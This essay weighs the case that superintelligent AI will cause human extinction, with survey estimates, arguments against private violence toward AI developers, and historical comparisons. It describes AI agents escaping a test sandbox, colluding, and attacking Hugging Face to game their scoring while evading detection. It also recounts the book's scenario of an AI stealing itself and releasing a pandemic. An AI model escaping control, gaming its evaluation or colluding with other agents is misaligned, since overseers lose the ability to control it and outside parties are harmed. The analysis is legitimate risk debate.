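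*The Problem* (2024), published by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, argues that AI progress won't stop near the human level. Programs that play the board game Go took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The book compares a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

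Human survival would then depend on whether it suited the AI. An AI with some strange goal could have reason to get rid of people without hating them, since they use land and energy and might try to switch it off. In the book's fictional example, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

As for AGI, MIRI expects it to lead quickly to superintelligence, because AIs as good as human researchers could design better successors.

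AGI would therefore kill everyone only if it had the wrong goals, its developers failed to correct it, it defeated everyone who resisted, and it left nobody alive. If each of these has a 90% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is about 66%. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. For extinction to be that likely, each step would have to be almost 99.9% likely. Yudkowsky could answer that the danger would recur. If one company built a safe superintelligence by luck, another might build a lethal one a year later, and even a moderate risk adds up over many attempts. This answer is fair unless the first superintelligence helped people prevent the second.

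### The disputed steps

Kraus accepts that today's models are opaque and that companies are building AIs that act in goal-directed ways. He thinks the rest of the case depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give a superintelligence goals that people would want (alignment), whether an AI with the wrong goals would win, and what would happen before anyone built it.

On alignment, he doubts the comparison with evolution, because AI developers can pause, test the results and change the design, which no one could do with evolution. Developers could also use AIs to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. The second claim seems too sweeping, because people can often check work they could never have produced. But it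 has some force here, since the only conclusive test of a method for controlling a superintelligence is to use it on one.

Critics also doubt that intelligence alone would give an AI enough power. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge that it can get only from observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that some later model will be more intelligent than people. Alexander may well be right, but his reply doesn't show how long the later model's experiments would take. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to learn more from existing data and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

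An engineered virus is the weapon people discuss most often. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*) that a virus designed by an AI would probably fail, because the temperature, the order of the steps and much else have to be right. If it were that simple, he said, designing drugs would be easy. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a smarter AI tricking a scientist into making the virus, since many scientists already ask AIs which experiments to run. Even a virus that killed 99% of people would leave 82 million alive. To cause extinction, the AI would have to hunt down the survivors or make the planet uninhabitable, although an AI that had already defeated humanity would have plenty of time to do so.

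Kraus's third question concerns the years before superintelligence. When the book's story begins, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus found this implausible. Part of the story may have come true. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician claimed in November 2026 to have proved the hypothesis with Claude. But by then companies were testing their models and had paused some work after alarming results, much as Kraus expected.

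He also asks why safety methods that work on weaker AIs should suddenly fail on the first AI able to kill everyone. In another review, *More Was Possible*, Collier also complains that the book doesn't fully explain its premises. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't depend much on thresholds. They are right that somebody must build the first AI capable of defeating humanity, however gradual the progress. But gradual progress would make the last harmless AI much more like the first dangerous one, so developers could learn more from the harmless one's failures.

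### Losing control without dying out

An AI could permanently take control of the world and leave people alive. Keeping eight billion people fed might take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, so even slight concern for them could be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could reliably instil such concern. But an AI trained on human writing might acquire a little by accident, even if its other goals were alien to us.

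Public debate often confuses loss of control over AI with human extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which might or might not kill everyone.

The difference is large for anyone who adds up deaths. In Gan's example, assuming that loss of control kills a tenth of people instead of everyone cut the break-even number from about 4.8 billion to about 300 million. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long future may see much less difference, because people living under an AI's control might never build the civilisation Parfit hoped for. They might still have the viable population and food supply that Yudkowsky required for the world after a halt, though the AI might never let them reach the stars.

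### What the estimates measure

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In its best-known question, it asks how likely it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median answer from 1,321 people was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

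AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. The median answer had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, says that about a tenth of those invited replied, and that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Nobody knows whether those who ignored the invitation worry more or less than those who replied. Self-selection can affect the results. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%.

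The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the ambiguity about disempowerment by asking about deaths. In May and June 2026, it asked its expert panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Some answers assumed that progress up to 2030 would be slow, leaving AI as only a capable assistant. Others assumed rapid progress, producing AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate for 2100 as 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

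Individual researchers have given higher figures for extinction itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave his in September 2026 in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported Hubinger's figure. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (The Jerusalem Post) reported one from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called his own number "ridiculously high". The other two figures in the table come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

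| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | median 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | median 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, after slow progress | median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, after rapid progress | median 10% |
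| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within a decade | over 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction, no date | at least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction, no date | about 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | reportedly 70% |

The figure of 10% appears four times, but for quite different events. An AI that killed everyone within five years would also have killed more than a tenth of humanity, so the panel's median estimate for sudden extinction can't be above 10% even with rapid progress. The experts were told to assume very capable AI by 2030, and the median expert still put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, so the panel disagrees with Yudkowsky about more than when such AI will arrive. Some may doubt that it would become a superintelligence, and others that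 it would want to kill people or be able to.

Vaguer poll questions are of little use for estimating the chance of extinction. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll in which 30% of 103 researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a "major risk" to humanity within five years. A researcher could hold that view and still put the chance of extinction at 2%.

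None of these numbers is based on past cases, because there are none. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

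In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI invited to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it, according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*.

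This supports some of the book's argument. OpenAI had trained the agents to succeed, and they pursued success in a way that it didn't want and failed to detect. The agents also cooperated with each other, which is bad news for anyone who hopes that some AIs will keep others in check. (About 500 of them didn't join the attack, which is slightly better news.)

The attack provides much less evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to get a good score, and nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that they meant to harm anyone or seize lasting power. They left enough traces for people to reconstruct their actions. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that failures look like this while AIs are still too weak to defeat humanity, while a critic would say that such failures let developers fix problems before they become fatal.

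How much the attack should change someone's estimate that superintelligence would kill everyone depends on how much more likely they think such an attack would be if that were true than if it were false. Someone who starts at 10% and thinks the attack twice as likely if it were true should move to about 18%, while someone who thinks it equally likely either way should stay at 10%.

### The book's authors a year later

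Soares had not changed his mind by September 2026. He writes in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. He told Scripps News that he meant this literally, down to "the last human drawing the last breath". His colleague Rob Bensinger said in the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) that people still have very little ability to understand or control AIs' goals.

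Soares also claims that a weaker view is now mainstream among AI researchers: that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction. The AI Impacts survey partly supports this. About half of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, but their answers covered disempowerment as well as extinction and did not assume a rush to superintelligence.

"Most likely" is also a weaker claim than the book's title. It could mean a probability of 60%, and the ethical argument for accepting enormous losses depends heavily on whether the probability is 60% or close to 100%.

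### How high the probability has to be

Accepting some deaths could be justified without certainty that AGI would kill everyone, but Yudkowsky's reply set no limit on deaths except that a viable population survive. Someone who counts only people alive today would need to be nearly certain of extinction to accept that many deaths, even assuming that the halt is sure to prevent AGI and that AGI has no benefits. Even at the 99.5% probability of extinction he gave Roose, at least 41 million people would have to survive, about a thousand times the highest estimate of a viable population that Torres cites. To justify leaving only 40,000 survivors, the probability would have to be above 99.9995%.

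Giving great weight to future people lowers the probability of extinction needed to justify deaths from a halt, but the halt still has to reduce the risk. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because their reasons for expecting extinction are also reasons to expect slow progress during a halt. If people can't tell a correct solution to alignment from a wrong one, thirty more years might produce only more proposals, with no way to tell which ones work. They could reply that a halt would give researchers time to develop a different kind of AI that people can understand, or that the halt should last as long as necessary.

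The expert panel put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 eight percentage points lower in the slow scenario than in the rapid one, which gives a rough idea of what slower development might achieve. If each catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, that reduction would save about 66 million lives in expectation, and if each killed everyone, about 660 million. But the experts weren't estimating the effects of a halt. The world may be safer if progress is slow because AI turned out to be difficult than if it is slow because states keep bombing datacenters.

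### Evidence that could change the estimates

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and she compared claims that aren't to religious arguments. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by three critics from an AI company, makes a similar complaint about the book. The complaint is fair about the final prediction, since nobody would be left to confirm it and every year without a superintelligence is compatible with it. But people can test several of the steps that would come first.

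The speed at which AI improves itself is one of these. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and in November 2026 METR reported that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judging by test scores, and that most of the gain came from AI's own help. But Anthropic redacted the most important data. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI then published fuller data about its own work and found only a small increase on a similar measure. If later data showed the pace doubling repeatedly, developers would have less time to learn from each failure, and the sudden jump that Kraus doubts would become more likely. If progress stayed close to OpenAI's figure, or slowed when money and computing power ran short, the step from AGI to superintelligence would look much less automatic.

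Better control over AIs' goals would lower the estimates. To test that control, one team of researchers could train a model to have a harmful goal, and a second team could try to find and remove the goal without being told what it is. Success would be better evidence of control if the same methods kept working as models became more capable. Repeated failure would support Yudkowsky and Soares, as would finding that models behave well only when they can tell they are being tested.

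Laboratory work could also settle part of the dispute about power. If AIs that outperformed every mathematician still needed years of trial and error to produce a new drug, Pinker and Xing would look right about the limits of intelligence. An AI that could run a biology laboratory without people and get difficult experiments right the first time would be strong evidence against them.

A halt would limit this evidence. Researchers could keep studying existing models, but they couldn't test their methods on stronger ones, because no one would be allowed to build them.

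## Whether anyone may act on such a calculation

If AGI is almost certain to kill eight billion people, counting expected lives seems to justify nearly any act that might help stop it. Some critics conclude that anyone who believes extinction is nearly certain must, to be consistent, endorse violence against the people building AI. Since hardly any believers are violent, these critics suspect that they don't mean what they say. Yudkowsky's 2023 reply makes the charge harder to dismiss, because someone willing to accept billions of deaths in a war seems to have no grounds for refusing a single killing.

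In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky complains that some opponents also argue that because violence would be unacceptable, a belief that might justify it must be false. This is a fallacy, since what a superintelligence would do doesn't depend on how people react to the prospect. He compares his position to that of people in 1945 who expected a nuclear war if every country got the bomb. Nobody thought these people had to attack uranium mine owners to prove their sincerity, and they worked for treaties instead.

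Besides a belief about AI, the charge also depends on the claims that private violence would make extinction less likely and that a large enough benefit would excuse it. Opponents of violence can deny either one.

### The attack of April 2026

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set a gate on fire but injured nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas the same day at OpenAI's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. According to The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home*, the authorities say he wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example" to show he was sincere.

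The SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) also lists attempted arson and several other felonies. The man pleaded not guilty in May to the state charges, which carry 19 years to life, and also faces federal charges, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer said that he had publicly supported peaceful measures against AI and had acted during a mental health crisis. In July she said he had been in acute psychosis during the attack, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If she is right, the attack is poor evidence of how mentally well people act when they believe AI will cause extinction.

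The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected early reactions in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. As he understood it, the suspect had no formal role in the campaign group PauseAI but had posted 34 messages on its chat server, none of which explicitly called for violence. PauseAI condemned the attack. Two days after the attack, police arrested two other people for negligently firing a gun, and a local news outlet reported an apparent second attack on Altman's home. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that this incident was unrelated and had no connection to Altman.

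### Whether violence could stop AI

Yudkowsky's main reply is that private violence would not work, because AI companies and researchers are replaceable and a ban that doesn't apply everywhere protects nobody. He compares it to a parent killing puppies because their child has terminal cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, so it doesn't matter how certain the parent is of the diagnosis.

A commenter on the essay objected to the comparison because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas an attacker chooses someone he believes is driving the race. He may hope to gain time, or to frighten others into leaving the industry. Yudkowsky can answer that frightened companies would hire guards and carry on, perhaps in secret or under military protection, which would make them harder for outsiders to supervise. That prediction is probably right, but companies and governments might behave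 differently in future.

The reply is also too weak to dissuade someone who fully trusts the calculation. If extinction is otherwise certain, the break-even formula favours any act with even a slight chance of preventing it, however many people the act kills, so "This almost certainly won't work" is no objection. Yudkowsky would have to show that violence has no chance of helping, or that it would do more harm than good. He does argue that it harms his cause, but anyone who rejects murder only because of a forecast about its effects could change their mind if the forecast changes.

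### Whether it would be wrong even if it worked

Mowshowitz condemns violence as ineffective and says it "would be immoral even if it were effective". The moral objection doesn't depend on how easily a company can replace its staff. It fits the ordinary view that people have rights that limit what others may do to them, even for a good cause.

Someone who believes extinction is nearly certain might answer that such rules give way when enough lives are at stake. But threshold deontologists make that exception for someone who can avert the disaster, and a lone attacker has no good reason to think he can. The victims may also include people who have nothing to do with the danger, such as the security guard in one of the two counts of attempted murder.

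Force by a state might be excusable when people can foresee and avoid it, but private violence also lacks this excuse, because nobody can foresee and avoid an attack by strangers acting on private estimates. If everyone who thought an industry, a clinic or a politician would cause enough deaths felt free to attack, we would all be exposed to violence based on other people's estimates. Most of those attackers would be wrong, and the few who were right could not show this to the rest of us.

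Some critics think people who stress that violence is ineffective are hinting that they would use it if it worked. Mowshowitz calls this the worst argument of all. He says people focus on whether violence works because the answer isn't obvious, while nearly everyone already agrees that it is immoral. This is a fair defence of their motives, but a reader who doubts that violence is ineffective needs to hear the moral objection too.

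He also asks people worried about AI to stop calling its developers murderers, even if they think the word is accurate. The same advice would apply to Andreessen, who used the word for people who want to slow AI down.

### What violence does to a cause

Yudkowsky says statistics show that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with functioning police, though he gives no figures. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan think the main reason is that far more people will join a peaceful campaign, including friends and relatives of soldiers, and the soldiers may then refuse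 to shoot.

Critics doubt that nonviolence explains the whole difference. People may take up arms mainly against the harshest governments, which would be hard to defeat by any method. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for this statistically, but nobody can measure everything that makes a government hard to defeat. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that many of the campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan classed as nonviolent had included riots, and that riots in undemocratic countries tended to precede political reform. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of those since 2010 had succeeded, compared with only 8% of violent ones.

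All these campaigns were mass movements against governments, so they are a loose guide to what a lone attacker could achieve in a democracy. For a closer comparison, Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the American government listed as terrorist in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), and found that they achieved only 7% of their 42 policy aims. Omar Wasow (2020) found that peaceful black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s increased the Democratic vote in nearby counties, while violent ones turned white voters towards the Republicans and probably decided the 1968 presidential election.

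An attack on a laboratory can also kill someone uninvolved in the work it is meant to stop. In 1970, four opponents of the Vietnam War bombed a University of Wisconsin building that housed an army mathematics centre. They killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who had no connection with the centre, and did little damage to the centre itself. The local antiwar movement also lost much of its support because of the bombing.

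People can reasonably disagree about how much violence hurts a cause. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed research on protests was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another commenter replied that successful violent groups frighten people out of calling them violent, and that few academics want to publish a paper in favour of violence. These doubts about the statistics are sensible, but they give no reason to expect an attack on an AI company to succeed. Yudkowsky adds that some supporters of faster AI development openly taunt their opponents for not being violent, which suggests they expect violence by their opponents to help their own side.

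### Why the sum itself may be wrong

Even a careful person should distrust a calculation that favors killing. When eight billion lives are at stake, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in estimating how much an act would change the risk shifts the expected number of lives saved by eight million. An error that size could easily make a pointless murder seem to save lives. No one can estimate a single act's effect on the future of AI nearly that accurately.

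Choosing between many options makes the error worse. Suppose someone estimates how many lives each of a hundred possible acts would save, and the estimates are typically wrong by about a million in either direction. Even if none of the acts would change the number of deaths, the most promising one will appear to save about two and a half million lives. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It affects anyone who compares uncertain options, including people in governments and charities, but most of them have rules that exclude murder as an option and colleagues who can check the figures.

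In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that evolution has made people prone to believe they are breaking the rules for everyone's benefit when they are really serving themselves. If someone concludes that he should kill for the greater good, he is more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception to the rule. So Yudkowsky had a second reason to reject private violence long before the TIME article, and it holds even if violence might work. It should also worry an alliance about to bomb a datacenter, since its leaders are prone to the same self-deception, although they have to persuade more people.

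### When many people judge alone

Suppose that an attack would do only harm, and that a thousand people who fear AI each consider separately whether it would help. If each has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly concluding that it would, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. With ten thousand people, it is almost certain. Those who judge correctly can't undo the harm if someone who judges wrongly attacks.

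In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named a problem that arises when several people want the same good result, any one of them can act alone, and they disagree about whether acting would help. The person who acts will usually be the one who most overestimated the benefit, so the group will act too often even if everyone has good intentions and average judgement.

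Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people share their evidence before anyone acts, or agree to follow a majority. If people can't communicate, they suggest that each allow for the fact that their decision matters only when everyone else has held back. If someone favors violence and finds that thousands of people as frightened and well informed as he is have all rejected it, he has strong evidence that he has made a mistake.

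The same problem affects AI developers. If ten companies could each release a dangerous system, and each had a one in five chance of wrongly judging it safe, there would be an 89% chance that at least one would release it. The draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute would create a similar risk by letting any member attack a suspected project on credible evidence. Requiring several governments to agree would make a mistaken attack less likely.

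A majority can also be wrong. The engineers at a company may all have money and careers at stake, and a lone dissenter may be the only one thinking clearly. The unilateralist's curse weighs against killing, which nobody can correct afterwards, but it gives the dissenter little reason to keep quiet, because other people can check a whistleblower's claims and ignore them if they are mistaken.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

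A calculation can also go wrong when all its figures are right. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is absurd, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh its improbability, so anyone who simply multiplies the probability by the number of deaths has to pay. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging and presented it as a problem for such reasoning.

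His own fear of AI is not of this kind, because he thinks extinction is likely. But someone considering an attack has to estimate how much it would change the risk, and that change is tiny even if the risk is 99%. With Sagan's 500 trillion future people, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion would save 500 expected lives, which might seem to justify a killing. But the killing could equally well raise the risk by the same amount, for example by discrediting the people who want a treaty, and then 500 expected lives would be lost.

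Ignoring very small probabilities also leads to trouble, though it seems the obvious solution. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine someone with one year left to live. She can exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten good years, then exchange that for a slightly smaller chance of a hundred, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, she has given up her year for less than one chance in a billion trillion of an immense lifespan. She has only three options, all unattractive: accept this result, refuse an exchange that offers ten times as many years at almost the same odds, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

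But one can reject murder without solving the paradox. A person who stakes her remaining year on very long odds is gambling with her own life, while an attacker takes someone else's without knowing whether that would improve the odds.

### Ehrlich's famine

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and he could not see how India would feed 200 million more people by 1980. He wanted population control in the United States, by compulsion if voluntary methods failed. An Indian minister had proposed sterilising every man with three or more children. Ehrlich thought the American government should have pressed India to do it, which he called "coercion in a good cause", and should have supplied helicopters and surgical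 instruments.

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency and suspended many civil liberties. Her son Sanjay then led a sterilisation campaign with quotas for local officials. Some officials withheld wages from people who refused the operation or failed to recruit others, and police rounded up men in some villages. Doctors sterilised more than eight million people in the year to March 1977, about three times as many as the year before. An official inquiry later counted 1,774 deaths connected with the operations. Many foreign experts approved of the campaign at the time. The historian Matthew Connelly recounts in *Fatal Misconception* (2008) that Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, visited in 1976 and praised India for finally tackling its population problem.

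Ehrlich's figures might have made the sterilisation campaign look clearly worthwhile. If 200 million people were going to starve, and the sterilisations prevented only 1% of those deaths, they would have saved more than a thousand people for each one they killed. That would satisfy even a threshold deontologist who required a thousand lives saved for each person killed.

The famine never came on anything like that scale. Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, in countries such as Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia, and drought, war and bad government were major causes. Indian farmers were already planting new varieties of wheat when Ehrlich's book appeared, and the harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. India's population has since grown to more than 1.4 billion. Its birth rate fell anyway, mostly after the emergency, as people grew richer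 and more girls went to school. The coercion also damaged family planning. Gandhi lost the 1977 election, partly because of the sterilisations, and the number of operations fell below a million the following year.

The comparison has limits. India had its own reasons for the campaign and had run a family planning programme since 1952, so Ehrlich didn't cause it. One failed forecast is also weak evidence of how often alarming forecasts fail, and anyone who wants to ignore a warning can find a few earlier warnings that were wrong. Ehrlich later argued that warnings like his had encouraged people to act, and that hunger and related diseases had still killed a great many people.

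AI may also be a harder problem than hunger. Farmers had good reason to grow more food, whereas competing companies have strong reasons to build the superintelligence Yudkowsky fears. Once a famine begins, governments can still send grain to most of the people it threatens, but a superintelligence might leave no survivors to help.

India's campaign also had a government's authority, which made things worse for most of its victims. The courts could do little for them during the emergency, and the government postponed the election due in 1976, so victims could not vote it out until March 1977. Anyone who trusts states to use force against AI needs some assurance that courts, a free press and elections would still work while states were doing so.

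### When waiting is the mistake

Waiting for better evidence can also kill people. In 1943, when the poor in Bengal could no longer afford food, the provincial government never formally declared a famine, a step that would have obliged it to provide relief. The British war cabinet refused repeated requests for ships to bring enough grain. Between two and three million people died. Officials who doubted the reports of hunger, or thought other needs more urgent, made a far deadlier mistake than India's government did in 1976.

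People who expect extinction can fairly ask what they should do if governments behave like that about AI, since obeying the law won't save anyone if governments never act. But private violence would be a very poor response, because any government that refused to restrain AI companies would probably protect them, with its army if necessary. Persuading that government may be slow and difficult, but it is more likely to work than fighting it.

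Doubt about a forecast is also a stronger reason against some acts than others. An official in Bengal who wasn't sure a famine had begun could still have asked for grain, because sending food to people who turned out not to need it would have done little harm. Someone who is only fairly sure that AI will kill us can publish the evidence, leave a job at an AI company or campaign for a treaty, and can stop if the danger proves exaggerated.
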